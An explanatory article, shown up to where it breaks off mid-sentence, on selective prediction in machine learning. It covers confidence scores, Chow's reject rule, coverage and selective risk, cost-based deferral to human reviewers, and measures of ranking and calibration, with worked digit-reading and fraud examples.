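# Trust scores and calibrated deferral: when a predictive model should decline to predict

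## Predictions, confidence scores and the option to decline

A predictive model is a program that learns from past examples to infer something unknown, such as which digit a photograph shows, whether a payment is fraudulent, or how much electricity a city will use tomorrow. A model normally answers every time, even when it is likely to be wrong. Selective prediction, also known as prediction with a reject option, allows the system to decline. The system gives each prediction a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right, and withholds the prediction when the score is too low. A person, a second program or a safe default then handles the case. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the subject back to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman and attribute the renewed interest in it to the spread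 of applications.

Letting a model decline to predict is useful because its errors are rarely spread evenly across cases. If most errors fall in a small share of cases that the system can identify beforehand, a hospital or a bank can automate the rest and have its experts handle that share. But the system may fail to identify those cases, because the true answer isn't yet known when it decides whether to predict. It has only its score to go by, and the score can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

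### From an input to a score

Most uses call for either a classifier or a regression model. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand in megawatts.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain classification with a machine that reads handwritten zip codes. Given an image of one digit, the machine computes a score for each of the ten possible digits and outputs the digit with the highest. In a neural network the last step is usually the softmax function, which turns ten raw numbers, z₀ to z₉, into ten class probabilities:

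probability of digit i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉))

Suppose that for one scrawled digit the raw numbers are 2 for "4", 1.5 for "9" and −3 for each of the other eight. The formula then gives 60% to "4", 37% to "9" and about 0.4% to each of the rest, so the model predicts 4. The ten values always add up to 100%, but this does not guarantee that six in ten predictions with a 60% score are right. The match between scores and actual accuracy is called calibration, and it has to be tested separately.

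The simplest confidence score is the largest class probability, here 0.60. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls it the softmax response. Besides a score, the system needs only a threshold, below which it declines. The survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes such a system as a pair of functions, f and g. f makes the prediction, and g equals 1 if the score is at least the threshold and 0 otherwise. The system outputs f's prediction only when g is 1. The zip-code reader therefore declines the scrawl if the threshold is 0.80 but answers 4 if it is 0.50.

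Regression needs a different score because a forecast of 900 megawatts has no class probabilities. One can instead estimate the expected squared error for similar inputs and decline to predict when the estimate exceeds a limit. Hendrickx and colleagues also allow a tolerance, so that a small error, such as one megawatt, doesn't count as a mistake.

### Coverage and selective risk

Declining always makes a system less useful in one respect, so a fair description of it takes two numbers:

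coverage = cases on which the model predicts / all cases

selective risk = wrong predictions / cases on which the model predicts

Ruggieri and Pugnana give general formulas for coverage, φ = E[g(x)], and selective risk, R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, where x is the input, y is the true answer, E is the average over all cases, and ℓ is the loss on one prediction (1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is right). For a regression model, ℓ can be the squared error.

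Ten invented cases from the zip-code reader, sorted by score, show how the two numbers move.

| Case | Predicted | Score | True digit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.99 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 8 | 0.96 | 8 | right |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 7 | wrong |
| 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 5 | right |
| 6 | 2 | 0.84 | 2 | right |
| 7 | 6 | 0.77 | 6 | right |
| 8 | 4 | 0.68 | 9 | wrong |
| 9 | 7 | 0.59 | 7 | right |
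| 10 | 3 | 0.47 | 5 | wrong |

Without a threshold, the model predicts on all ten cases and gets three wrong, an error rate of 30%. A threshold of 0.60 removes cases 9 and 10. Coverage is then 8/10, or 80%, and two of the eight remaining predictions are wrong, so selective risk is 2/8, or 25%. A threshold of 0.80 leaves six cases with one error, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%. However, two of the four predictions withheld at this threshold were correct, and selective risk does not account for that loss.

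The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves through its whole range. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk provided the score is well chosen, according to *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra. Otherwise risk can rise, as it does in the ten cases. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 removes cases 5 and 6, which are both right, but keeps case 4, which is wrong, so selective risk rises from 17% to 25%. The confident error drops out only above 0.93, where the system predicts on three of the ten cases.

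*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curve with the best one possible, which comes from a score that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, such a score gives perfect accuracy at any coverage c up to a, and accuracy a/c beyond that. For the zip-code reader a is 0.7, so a perfect score would allow 70% coverage with no errors. At 80% coverage it would give a selective risk of 12.5%, half the reader's actual risk. The paper attributes the shortfall partly to the score's bad ordering, and also to the limits of the model itself, the small number of test cases, changes in the data, and labels that nobody could predict from the input.

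On real data the gain can still be large. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten classes. It misclassified about 6.5% of them. When it declined photographs whose softmax response fell below a threshold, the error rate on the held-out photographs it still classified was 3.8% at 93% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage. By these figures, the fifth of photographs it declined at the lower coverage contained roughly nine tenths of all the errors, but about three in four of the withheld predictions would have been correct. Someone has to handle the declined cases, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do and how much work the reviews take.

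Two models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different curves. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single network with the average of two networks on labeling 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal. The single network was 96.6% accurate and the average was 97.3% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when the predictions were ranked from highest score to lowest, the single network made its first error at 18.3% coverage and the average at 72.8%.

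Those two percentages are fragile because each depends on a single wrong prediction, the one with the highest score. The area under the whole risk-coverage curve is a more stable measure, and the average of two networks did better on that too. Its area was about half the single network's, and it was smaller in each of five test splits. But Albzour and Lam weight every error equally when they compute selective risk, although in cancer screening a missed abnormality is worse than a false alarm. At full coverage, the average missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network missed 10.

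### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Each handwritten 4 and 9 in the training data can be plotted as a dot. The dot's horizontal position shows how close the loop at the top is to being closed, and its height shows how straight the stem is. The 4s form a cloud on the left and the 9s form one on the right. The clouds overlap in the middle because some people's 4s look just like other people's 9s. A simple classifier draws a line down through the overlap and labels everything to the left a 4.

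A new dot can be hard to classify reliably because it is ambiguous or unfamiliar. An ambiguous dot lands in the overlap, where half of the neighbouring dots are 4s and half are 9s. An unfamiliar dot lands in a far corner of the sheet, where there are no other dots, perhaps because the camera has photographed an insect squashed on the envelope (Rudner and Toner's example). Ruggieri and Pugnana use a similar picture to illustrate two remedies, declining in a band along the line and declining outside the area that the training data occupy. Researchers call the first ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection.

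The two kinds of uncertainty behind them are called aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both, but only the second can be resolved, by checking a dictionary. Similarly, another million 4s and 9s would locate the overlap more precisely but not remove it, while labelled examples from the empty corner could show the model what belongs there.

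A score that reflects only distance from the dividing line is low in the overlap, as it should be, but it may be very high in the far corner because the corner is a long way from the line. Hendrickx and colleagues note that models which learn only how to separate the classes mostly have no information about how common an input is. The softmax function adds another problem, because it must divide 100% among the ten digits even when the input is an insect.

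The rule that more data helps with unfamiliar cases but not with ambiguous ones is not quite reliable in either part. Whether classes overlap depends on which measurements the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, also treats extra measurements as a way to reduce the supposedly irreducible kind. For the zip code, the town name on the envelope would often settle whether the writer meant 4 or 9, but more examples of the same narrow kind would not.

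The other half fails when the new data don't cover the cases the model is uncertain about. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a model of two regions. All the training data come from the first region and carry no information about the rule that governs the second. Adding more examples from the first region therefore leaves uncertainty about the second unchanged, while in the simplest version of the model, one labelled example from the second removes all of it. Young also analyses the case where ordinary data collection reaches the second region, but rarely. If one envelope in a million carries an insect, a training set far smaller than a million envelopes teaches the model almost nothing about insects, and it is cheaper to photograph some insects directly than to collect more envelopes.

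Another objection to distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is that, in practice, estimates of the two can be almost interchangeable. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which many standard methods produced estimates of the two with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean an identical order). The distinction is still a good guide to whether a further measurement or examples of a new kind would help, but a system that reports a number for each does not necessarily separate them.

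### What happens to a declined case

Ruggieri and Pugnana list four things a system can do when a prediction is doubtful: give no output, pass the case to another model, pass it to a human expert, or give the prediction together with an estimate of its uncertainty. These call for separate words. To decline is only to withhold the prediction. To defer is to decline and hand the case to a person who decides it, such as a clerk who reads the envelope. A fallback is anything else that takes over: a slower and better model, a second photograph, a delay, a tray for undeliverable mail. (Ruggieri and Pugnana use "deferring" for the handover to another model as well.)

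Alternatively, the system can show its uncertainty with each prediction, withholding nothing. The clerk sees "4, 60%" and decides whether to look at the envelope. Ruggieri and Pugnana recommend this where declining would do harm, as in a medical emergency or when a car is about to collide. The uncertainty estimate can then inform whoever is in charge or trigger a fixed rule, though in the car there may be time only for the rule.

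Coverage and selective risk describe the cases that the model keeps. What happens to the others needs a further term:

error rate of the whole system = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate on the declined cases

For the zip-code reader with a threshold of 0.80, the first product is 0.6 × 1/6, or 10%. The clerk handles the other 40% of digits. If the clerk misreads a quarter of those, the total error is 20%, compared with 30% for the model alone. If the clerk misreads half of them, the total is also 30%, so deferring doesn't reduce errors. That rate is not unlikely for digits in the overlap, where the clerk works from the same scrawl as the model.

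"Trust" is an ambiguous word in this field. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review across several disciplines, reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude one party has toward another, and trustworthiness is a property of that other party. The "trust score" that Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) concerns trustworthiness. It helps judge whether a particular prediction is likely to be right, regardless of how anyone feels about the model. A user's trust may not match the score. For example, a clerk who has watched a digit-reading model succeed all morning may accept its next 4 without checking, although the score is 0.60 and the writer meant a 9.

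## When declining costs less than predicting

Paying a clerk to read every smudged envelope may cost more than the misdirected letters would. Once we know what each outcome costs, we can calculate how sure a model should be before it predicts.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, made this calculation in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. A second paper, from 1970, put the result in its simplest form. Agrawala (1977) reprints both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

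Let p be the probability that the most likely class is the true one. If the model predicts that class, then

expected cost of predicting = p × cost of a right prediction + (1 − p) × cost of a wrong prediction

Declining has a fixed cost, which lies between the other two. Setting the two options equal and solving for p shows that the model should predict only when

p ≥ 1 − t, where t = (cost of declining − cost of a right prediction) / (cost of a wrong prediction − cost of a right prediction)

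If a right prediction costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, t is the cost of declining. The model should then predict only when its top class probability is at least 1 − t. For example, if misreading a digit costs five times as much as having a clerk look at it, t is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. The rule considers only the most likely class because any other prediction has a higher expected cost when all errors cost the same.

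As Chow pointed out in 1970, t is also an upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions, because each has at most a probability t of being wrong. If t is large enough, the model never declines. When there are ten digits to choose from, this happens when t is above 0.9, because the most likely digit always has a probability of at least 10%, and for a yes-or-no decision the limit is 0.5.

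The derivation assumes that p is the true probability, which may differ from the model's estimate. It also assumes that the costs are known, that declining costs the same for every case, and that any number of cases can be declined. The first assumption was already a concern in 1957, when Chow conceded that realistic statistics on noise in printing and scanning are usually hard to obtain.

If a model's probabilities are correct, we can calculate its error rate from the share of cases it declines at each threshold, without labeling any cases. Chow suggested checking the probabilities by comparing this theoretical trade-off between errors and declined cases with the one observed on real data. A large gap means that the probabilities are inaccurate.

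When the estimated class probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000). The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a digit reader's confidence scores are too high for 4s but not for 9s, a stricter threshold for 4s could compensate.

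### A worked example

Suppose a bank's model labels payments as fraudulent or genuine. A wrong automatic decision costs $100 and a review costs $5. The reviewer errs on 4% of cases, and those mistakes cost $100 too. Then

cost of deferring = 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9

expected cost of predicting = (1 − p) × 100

The model should act only when it is at least 91% sure (p ≥ 0.91), because below that deferring costs less than predicting. On a payment where it is 97% sure, acting costs $3 on average. Where it is 80% sure, acting costs $20 on average, which is $11 more than the reviewer. Ruggieri and Pugnana's general formula for deferral has the same structure. It allows the loss on an expert's decision to be above zero even when the expert is right, because asking the expert has a cost.

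The threshold depends on how good the reviewer is.

| Reviewer's error rate | Cost of deferring | Model acts when it is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 | 95% sure |
| 4% | $9 | 91% sure |
| 10% | $15 | 85% sure |
| 20% | $25 | 75% sure |
| 45% | $50 | 50% sure (always) |

A more accurate reviewer therefore gets more work, because it becomes worthwhile to send payments on which the model is fairly sure.

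Inaccurate probabilities also raise the bank's costs in this example. Suppose the model reports 95% for a group of payments on which it is right only 85% of the time. It acts on them at an average cost of $15 each, when a review would have cost $9. If it instead reports 85% where it is right 95% of the time, the bank pays $9 for each review when acting would have cost $5 on average.

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, use similar prices to judge whole models. They count a right prediction as worth 1, a declined case as 0 and a wrong prediction as −k, which gives

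value per case = coverage × (accuracy − k × (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is measured on the cases the model keeps. With these prices Chow's threshold is k/(k + 1), or about 91% when an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. A model that answers every case with 90% accuracy then has a value of 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the organisation would do better without it. Sayin and colleagues argue that people who choose between models by accuracy alone are setting k to zero, usually without realising it. In their experiments, simple models with good calibration often had more value than complex models that were hard to calibrate.

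### Two thresholds for a yes-or-no decision

Missing a fraud and blocking a genuine payment rarely cost the same. Let q be the model's probability that a payment is fraudulent, and suppose that a missed fraud costs $200, a false alarm costs $50 and a perfect reviewer costs $5. The bank should

- approve automatically when q × 200 ≤ 5, so when q is at most 2.5%
- block automatically when (1 − q) × 50 ≤ 5, so when q is at least 90%

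and send everything in between to the reviewer. If the reviewer errs on 4% of fraudulent payments and 4% of genuine ones, a review is worth less and the band narrows to between 3.6% and 77%. When both kinds of error cost $100, the same reviewer gives limits of 9% and 91%. This is the single 91% threshold again, applied once to each label.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from a fixed number of reviews instead of a price per review. They assume that the predicted probabilities are true and that the reviewer is never wrong. Without a review, the chance of error is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and a review removes it. To get as many decisions right as possible, the bank should therefore review the payments with probabilities closest to 50%.

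When the two errors have unequal costs, a review saves the most at a q other than 50%. In the $200 and $50 example, that point is q = 20%, where approving and blocking have the same expected cost. Muric and Minton describe a similar shift for the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of true cases found. The cut-off that maximises F1 is never above 50%.

The main objective in their formal statement is the expected number of true positives, which ignores false alarms, so labelling every payment fraudulent would maximise it without any reviews. They also mention total correct decisions and cost-weighted errors as alternatives, and a bank would need one of those.

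### A price, a ceiling or a floor

Many organisations can't put a price on a declined case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that this is difficult when errors and declined cases come in different units, as with missed tumors and minutes of a radiologist's time. There are two ways to avoid the price:

- set a ceiling on selective risk and predict on as many cases as it allows
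- set a floor on coverage and make selective risk as low as possible

The floor suits an organisation that knows how many cases its staff can handle but not what each one costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) makes this point and credits Chow's 1957 paper with solving both the problem with a floor and the one with a fixed penalty for declining.

The three approaches can lead to the same decisions. Suppose cases fall into five equally common groups and the model's true chance of error in each is known.

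| Group | Chance of error | Coverage if the model predicts down to this group | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 1.0% |
| B | 2% | 40% | 1.5% |
| C | 3% | 60% | 2.0% |
| D | 10% | 80% | 4.0% |
| E | 30% | 100% | 9.2% |

If an error costs $100 and declining costs between $10 and $30, the model should predict on groups A to D and decline on group E. Capping selective risk at 4% or requiring at least 80% coverage leads to the same decisions.

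Franc and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the true probabilities are known. In all three problems, an optimal system chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the problem. If declining carries a fixed loss, the threshold equals that loss. If there is a ceiling on the average loss of accepted cases, the threshold is usually higher than the ceiling, because the safest cases pull the average down. Group D should therefore be accepted even though its chance of error is 10%. A manager who wanted a 4% error rate and demanded 96% confidence for every prediction would send group D to review unnecessarily.

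A floor of 70% falls in the middle of group D, whose cases all carry the same risk, so the system breaks the tie by predicting on a randomly chosen half of them. Such ties usually disappear when the scores vary continuously.

The table also shows that further reviews avoid fewer errors each. In every 100 cases, declining the 20 in group E avoids six errors, while declining the 20 in group D as well avoids only two more. Chow proved more generally that each additional case declined at the threshold t avoids t errors on average. When the error rate is already low, lowering it further therefore takes many reviews for each error avoided.

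Franc and colleagues also prove that the score needn't be a probability, as long as it ranks cases correctly by risk. The threshold can then come from tuning data. This matters most for the ceiling and the floor. Chow's rule needs a true probability because it takes its threshold straight from the costs. For a floor, Ruggieri and Pugnana describe setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out cases, which don't need labels. A ceiling does require labelled cases, and guaranteeing that it will hold on new ones is a separate statistical problem.

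The choice between the three matters more when the mix of cases changes. Suppose group E grows to half of all cases and the other four groups split the rest equally. Under the same price or ceiling, the model still predicts on groups A to D, and the share of cases it declines rises from 20% to 50%. If the organisation insists on 80% coverage instead, the model has to predict on more than half of group E, and selective risk rises from 4% to almost 14%. The change therefore means more work for reviewers under a price or ceiling, but more errors for the people affected by the decisions under a coverage floor.

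### The argument for deferral in six premises

Chow's rule treats the cost of declining as a single known number. In the bank's first example that number is $9, which is correct only if a reviewer is available, charges $5 and errs on 4% of the payments the model sends them. The case for deferral has six premises, which cover facts like these as well as the quality of the score.

1. The score ranks errors low, so that wrong predictions tend to get lower scores than right ones. If this is false, declining reduces coverage without reducing selective risk. A model that errs on 10% of payments and has random scores will still err on about 10% of those it keeps.

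2. The score still ranks errors low on unfamiliar or changed cases. If this is false, a system can pass its tests and then make confident errors on a new kind of fraud. The reviewer won't see those payments, because their scores are above the threshold.

3. The threshold delivers the intended error limit. If this is false, a bank that wanted at most 4% of its automatic decisions to be wrong may get 8%, or it may pay for reviews that it didn't need.

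4. The recipient is likelier than the model to be right on the declined cases. A reviewer's average accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the cases that the model finds hard may be hard for people too. If the reviewer errs on 30% of the declined payments instead of 4%, deferring costs $35. A payment on which the model is 80% sure is then cheaper to decide automatically, at $20. In this example the reviewer's error rate has to be at least five percentage points lower than the model's to cover the $5 fee.

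5. People decide passed-on cases as well as their record suggests. The record may come from an ordinary mix of payments, or from reviewers who had more time and had not seen the model's guess. If they do worse in the new role, the bank will defer too many cases and overestimate how many errors it is catching.

6. Someone is available and the burden is acceptable. If this is false, declined payments wait, reviewers rush, or a fallback takes over that may be worse than the model. Some groups of customers may also face delays far more often than others.

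If the third premise fails, the bank can move the threshold, but no threshold will help if the first premise fails. The fourth and fifth premises matter only when a person decides the case. For example, a driverless car that pulls over when its score is low needs a safe place to stop, not an expert.

Deferring to a reviewer can reduce errors even if the reviewer is less accurate than the model overall. Suppose the model errs on 8% of all payments but on 40% of those with low scores, while the reviewer errs on 20% of payments whether their scores are low or not. Sending the reviewer only the low-scoring payments would halve the errors on those, even though having the reviewer handle every payment would more than double the total errors.

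## Ranking errors and stating their probability: two tests of a confidence score

The first premise of the case for deferral is that wrong predictions tend to get lower scores than right ones. The easiest scores to test come from the model itself, such as the probability of the top class. A score can rank cases well without giving accurate probabilities, and vice versa.

### Scores from one network or several

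The top class probability requires no extra computation, because a classifier already produces it. But it depends partly on chance in training, such as the random values a network starts from. A second network with the same design and data might classify the same scrawled digit as a 9.

An ensemble uses this. Engineers train several networks, often five, from different random starting points and average their class probabilities. The score is the highest average probability. Suppose three networks give a scrawl a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 9, and the other two give the reverse. The average for "4" is then 58%, although each network gives its own top answer 90%. Another score measures only how much the networks' probabilities differ. It fails to flag a scrawl for which all five networks give 50% to "4" and 50% to "9", because their probabilities are identical.

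Five networks take about five times as much computing as one. Two alternatives get several predictions from a single network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Test-time augmentation runs it on flipped or rotated copies of the image, which is a bad idea for digits because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

A third substitute uses checkpoints, the copies of a network that engineers save during training. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, applied it to images, time series and regression. For classification, the system compares each checkpoint's prediction with the final network's and adds up the disagreements:

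disagreement = sum over checkpoints t = 1 to T of (t/T)^k × (1 if checkpoint t predicts another class, otherwise 0)

The exponent k makes late disagreements count more. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), sets it to 3 in one set of experiments. Suppose five checkpoints classify a digit as 9, 9, 4, 9 and 4, and the last is the final network. The first, second and fourth disagree with it, so the disagreement score is 0.2³ + 0.4³ + 0.8³, or 0.58. If the labels were 9, 9, 4, 4 and 4, the score would be 0.07. The system declines to predict when the score is too high.

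Some designs instead train a separate part of the network to decide when to decline. *Towards Better Selective Classification* attributes the good results of these designs to better classifiers, and reports that the classifiers' own scores are better than the separate part at selecting which cases to predict.

### Measuring ranking and calibration

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The AUROC is 1 when every right prediction scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 for random scores.

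Of the predictions for the ten invented digits in the first section, seven are right and three are wrong, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Three right predictions outscore the wrong one at 0.93, six outscore the one at 0.68, and all seven outscore the one at 0.47. The right prediction therefore has the higher score in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that are right:

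ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

Squaring every score shows how the two measures differ.

| Case | Result | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | right | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 5 | right | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 6 | right | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7 | right | 0.77 | 0.59 |
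| 8 | wrong | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 | right | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Squaring the scores keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.76, but it changes their calibration. With two bins of five cases each, the upper bin's average score falls from 95% to 91%, while 80% of its predictions are right. The lower bin's average falls from 67% to 47%, while 60% of its predictions are right, so its scores were 7 points too high on average and are now 13 points too low.

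The ECE rises from 0.111 to 0.121. But if all ten cases went into one bin, it would fall from 0.111 to 0.013, because scores that are too high would cancel out scores that are too low. So an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the bins.

An office that wants to decline the worst 10% of cases needs only a good ranking. It would decline case 10 with either set of scores. Calibration matters when the threshold is based on costs. In the fraud example, the bank should act when at least 91% sure. Squaring the scores would turn an accurate 95% into 90%, so the bank would defer a payment it should decide automatically.

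Calibration also matters when the model can defer to a person whose accuracy is known. Suppose a clerk reads 80% of smudged digits correctly and the model's calibrated score for one such digit is 0.84. The model should make the prediction, but if it used the squared score, 0.71, it would defer to the clerk.

Good calibration doesn't help in choosing cases if the ranking is poor. If a model got seven of the ten digits right and reported 70% confidence for each of the ten, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5.

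### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The AUROC ignores how many errors the model makes. The area under the risk-coverage curve depends on both accuracy and ranking. Franc and colleagues compute it by accepting cases one at a time from the highest score down, calculating the selective risk after each, and averaging the results. For the ten digits it is 0.153. A perfect order would give 0.065, and a random order would on average give the model's error rate, 0.3.

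An accurate model can have a small area even if it ranks its errors badly. *When should we trust the annotation?* corrects for this with a relative area:

relative area = (area − perfect area) / (random area − perfect area)

This is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. For the ten digits it is 0.38.

The area also gives great weight to errors with the highest scores, because an error in first place counts towards the selective risk at every coverage. Among ten cases, such an error makes the risk 100% at 10% coverage and adds 29 times as much to the area as an error in last place.

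As a result, the score with the worse AUROC can have the better area. Suppose two scores each rank ten predictions, three of them wrong. Score A ranks the errors first, ninth and tenth, and score B ranks them fifth, sixth and seventh. A right prediction outscores a wrong one in 67% of pairs under A and 57% under B, yet the area is 0.324 for A, which is worse than random, and 0.197 for B.

Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases. The new area is the average risk of an error that the system fails to catch, and it depends only on accuracy and the AUROC:

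new area = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This gives 0.115 for A and 0.135 for B, so A is now better. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six data sets, and the new measure substantially changed the order of the scores on five of the six.

Neither area is ideal for choosing a score. Franc and colleagues point out that the original area estimates the expected selective risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random, but few organisations would pick it that way. A bank that plans to automate 90% of payments should compare scores by their selective risk at 90% coverage.

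### How far scores fall short of a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot measure a model against a perfect ranking of its predictions and call the shortfall the selective-classification gap. If a model is 80% accurate, its accuracy at 90% coverage is at most 80/90, or 88.9%. If it reaches 84%, the gap is 4.9 percentage points.

This gap has five sources, listed in the first section: unpredictable labels (noise), the limits of the model, bad ordering, small test sets and changes in the data. The term for bad ordering, ranking error, is the expected accuracy on the best possible selection of cases minus the expected accuracy on the actual selection. The term for small test sets halves when the number of cases quadruples. Rabanser and Papernot put changes in the data in one group with other practical faults, such as incomplete training and tied scores.

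The sum of the five is an upper limit on the gap and may exceed it. The five also overlap, since a larger network, for example, may both make fewer errors and rank them better.

One objection is that the benchmark is unreachable when labels are noisy. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every case. No score can raise its accuracy, since no case is safer than any other, but the benchmark is still 100% accuracy at 80% coverage. The 20-point gap is due entirely to noise. If the model were instead always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest, a good enough score could close the gap.

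Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge the assumption and list noise as a separate source. But a measured gap still doesn't show how much a better score could narrow it. To find out, an organisation would need to estimate the noise, for example by having several people label the same cases.

In their experiments, they averaged the gap over all coverages and compared the top class probability with three alternatives. The first was the same probability after temperature scaling, which rescales it to improve calibration. The second was self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful training examples and adds an output for declining. The third was an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the results for a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and on StanfordCars, which has 196 classes of car.

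| Score | CIFAR-100: gap | CIFAR-100: ECE | StanfordCars: gap | StanfordCars: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.176 | 0.110 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.159 | 0.025 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error and left the gap almost unchanged. The ensemble improved both.

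Replacing the small network with a larger one, ResNet-18, had a much bigger effect. On StanfordCars, the gap for the top class probability fell from 0.176 to 0.030. Part of such a fall comes from higher accuracy alone, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors that can be ranked wrongly. For a model with accuracy a, random scores give an average gap of a × ln(1/a), which is 0.35 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%.

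In their tests of language models, this correction removes the larger model's apparent advantage in ranking errors. They gave multiple-choice questions to two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad academic test, the larger model was more accurate (74.5% against 59.6%) and had a smaller gap (0.082 against 0.107). Random scores would have produced gaps of 0.219 for the larger model and 0.308 for the smaller, so the actual gaps were 37% and 35% of the random ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figure was 35% for both models.

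Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by how closely people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller Gemma, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. Random scores give an average gap of at most 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so the ranking on the second group was close to random or worse. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference between the groups to noise, though people and models may also disagree because a question is hard.

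A fairer test of ranking holds accuracy constant. Rabanser's thesis does this by stopping the training of the more accurate networks early. All the models in the next table classify 77% of CIFAR-100 photographs correctly, so they differ only in how they rank the photographs. The last column is 77% divided by coverage, capped at 100%.

| Coverage | Top class probability | Ensemble | Checkpoints | Perfect order |
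|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 83.1% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 100% |

The first premise holds here even for the simplest score. Declining half the photographs cuts the error rate from 23% to 6.6%. But at 90% coverage, where many organisations would want to operate, the top class probability achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain. The ensemble and the checkpoints each achieve about half, and the checkpoints require only one training run.

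Training methods can also damage the ranking. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one person's record. The thesis tested it on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was rare. Without privacy, the top class probability ranked right predictions on the rare class above wrong ones, but with strong privacy and a very rare class, it often ranked the wrong ones higher. Ensembles are a poor remedy because each extra network reveals more about the same records and so requires more noise. Checkpoints from a single private training run need no extra noise.

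### Why rescaling seldom helps

Many calibration methods adjust confidence scores without reversing the order of any two cases. For example, a method might learn from labelled cases that a score of 0.95 should be 0.85. If the adjustment creates no ties, the system accepts the same cases at any given coverage, so selective risk can't change.

Temperature scaling is slightly different. It divides each of the network's raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

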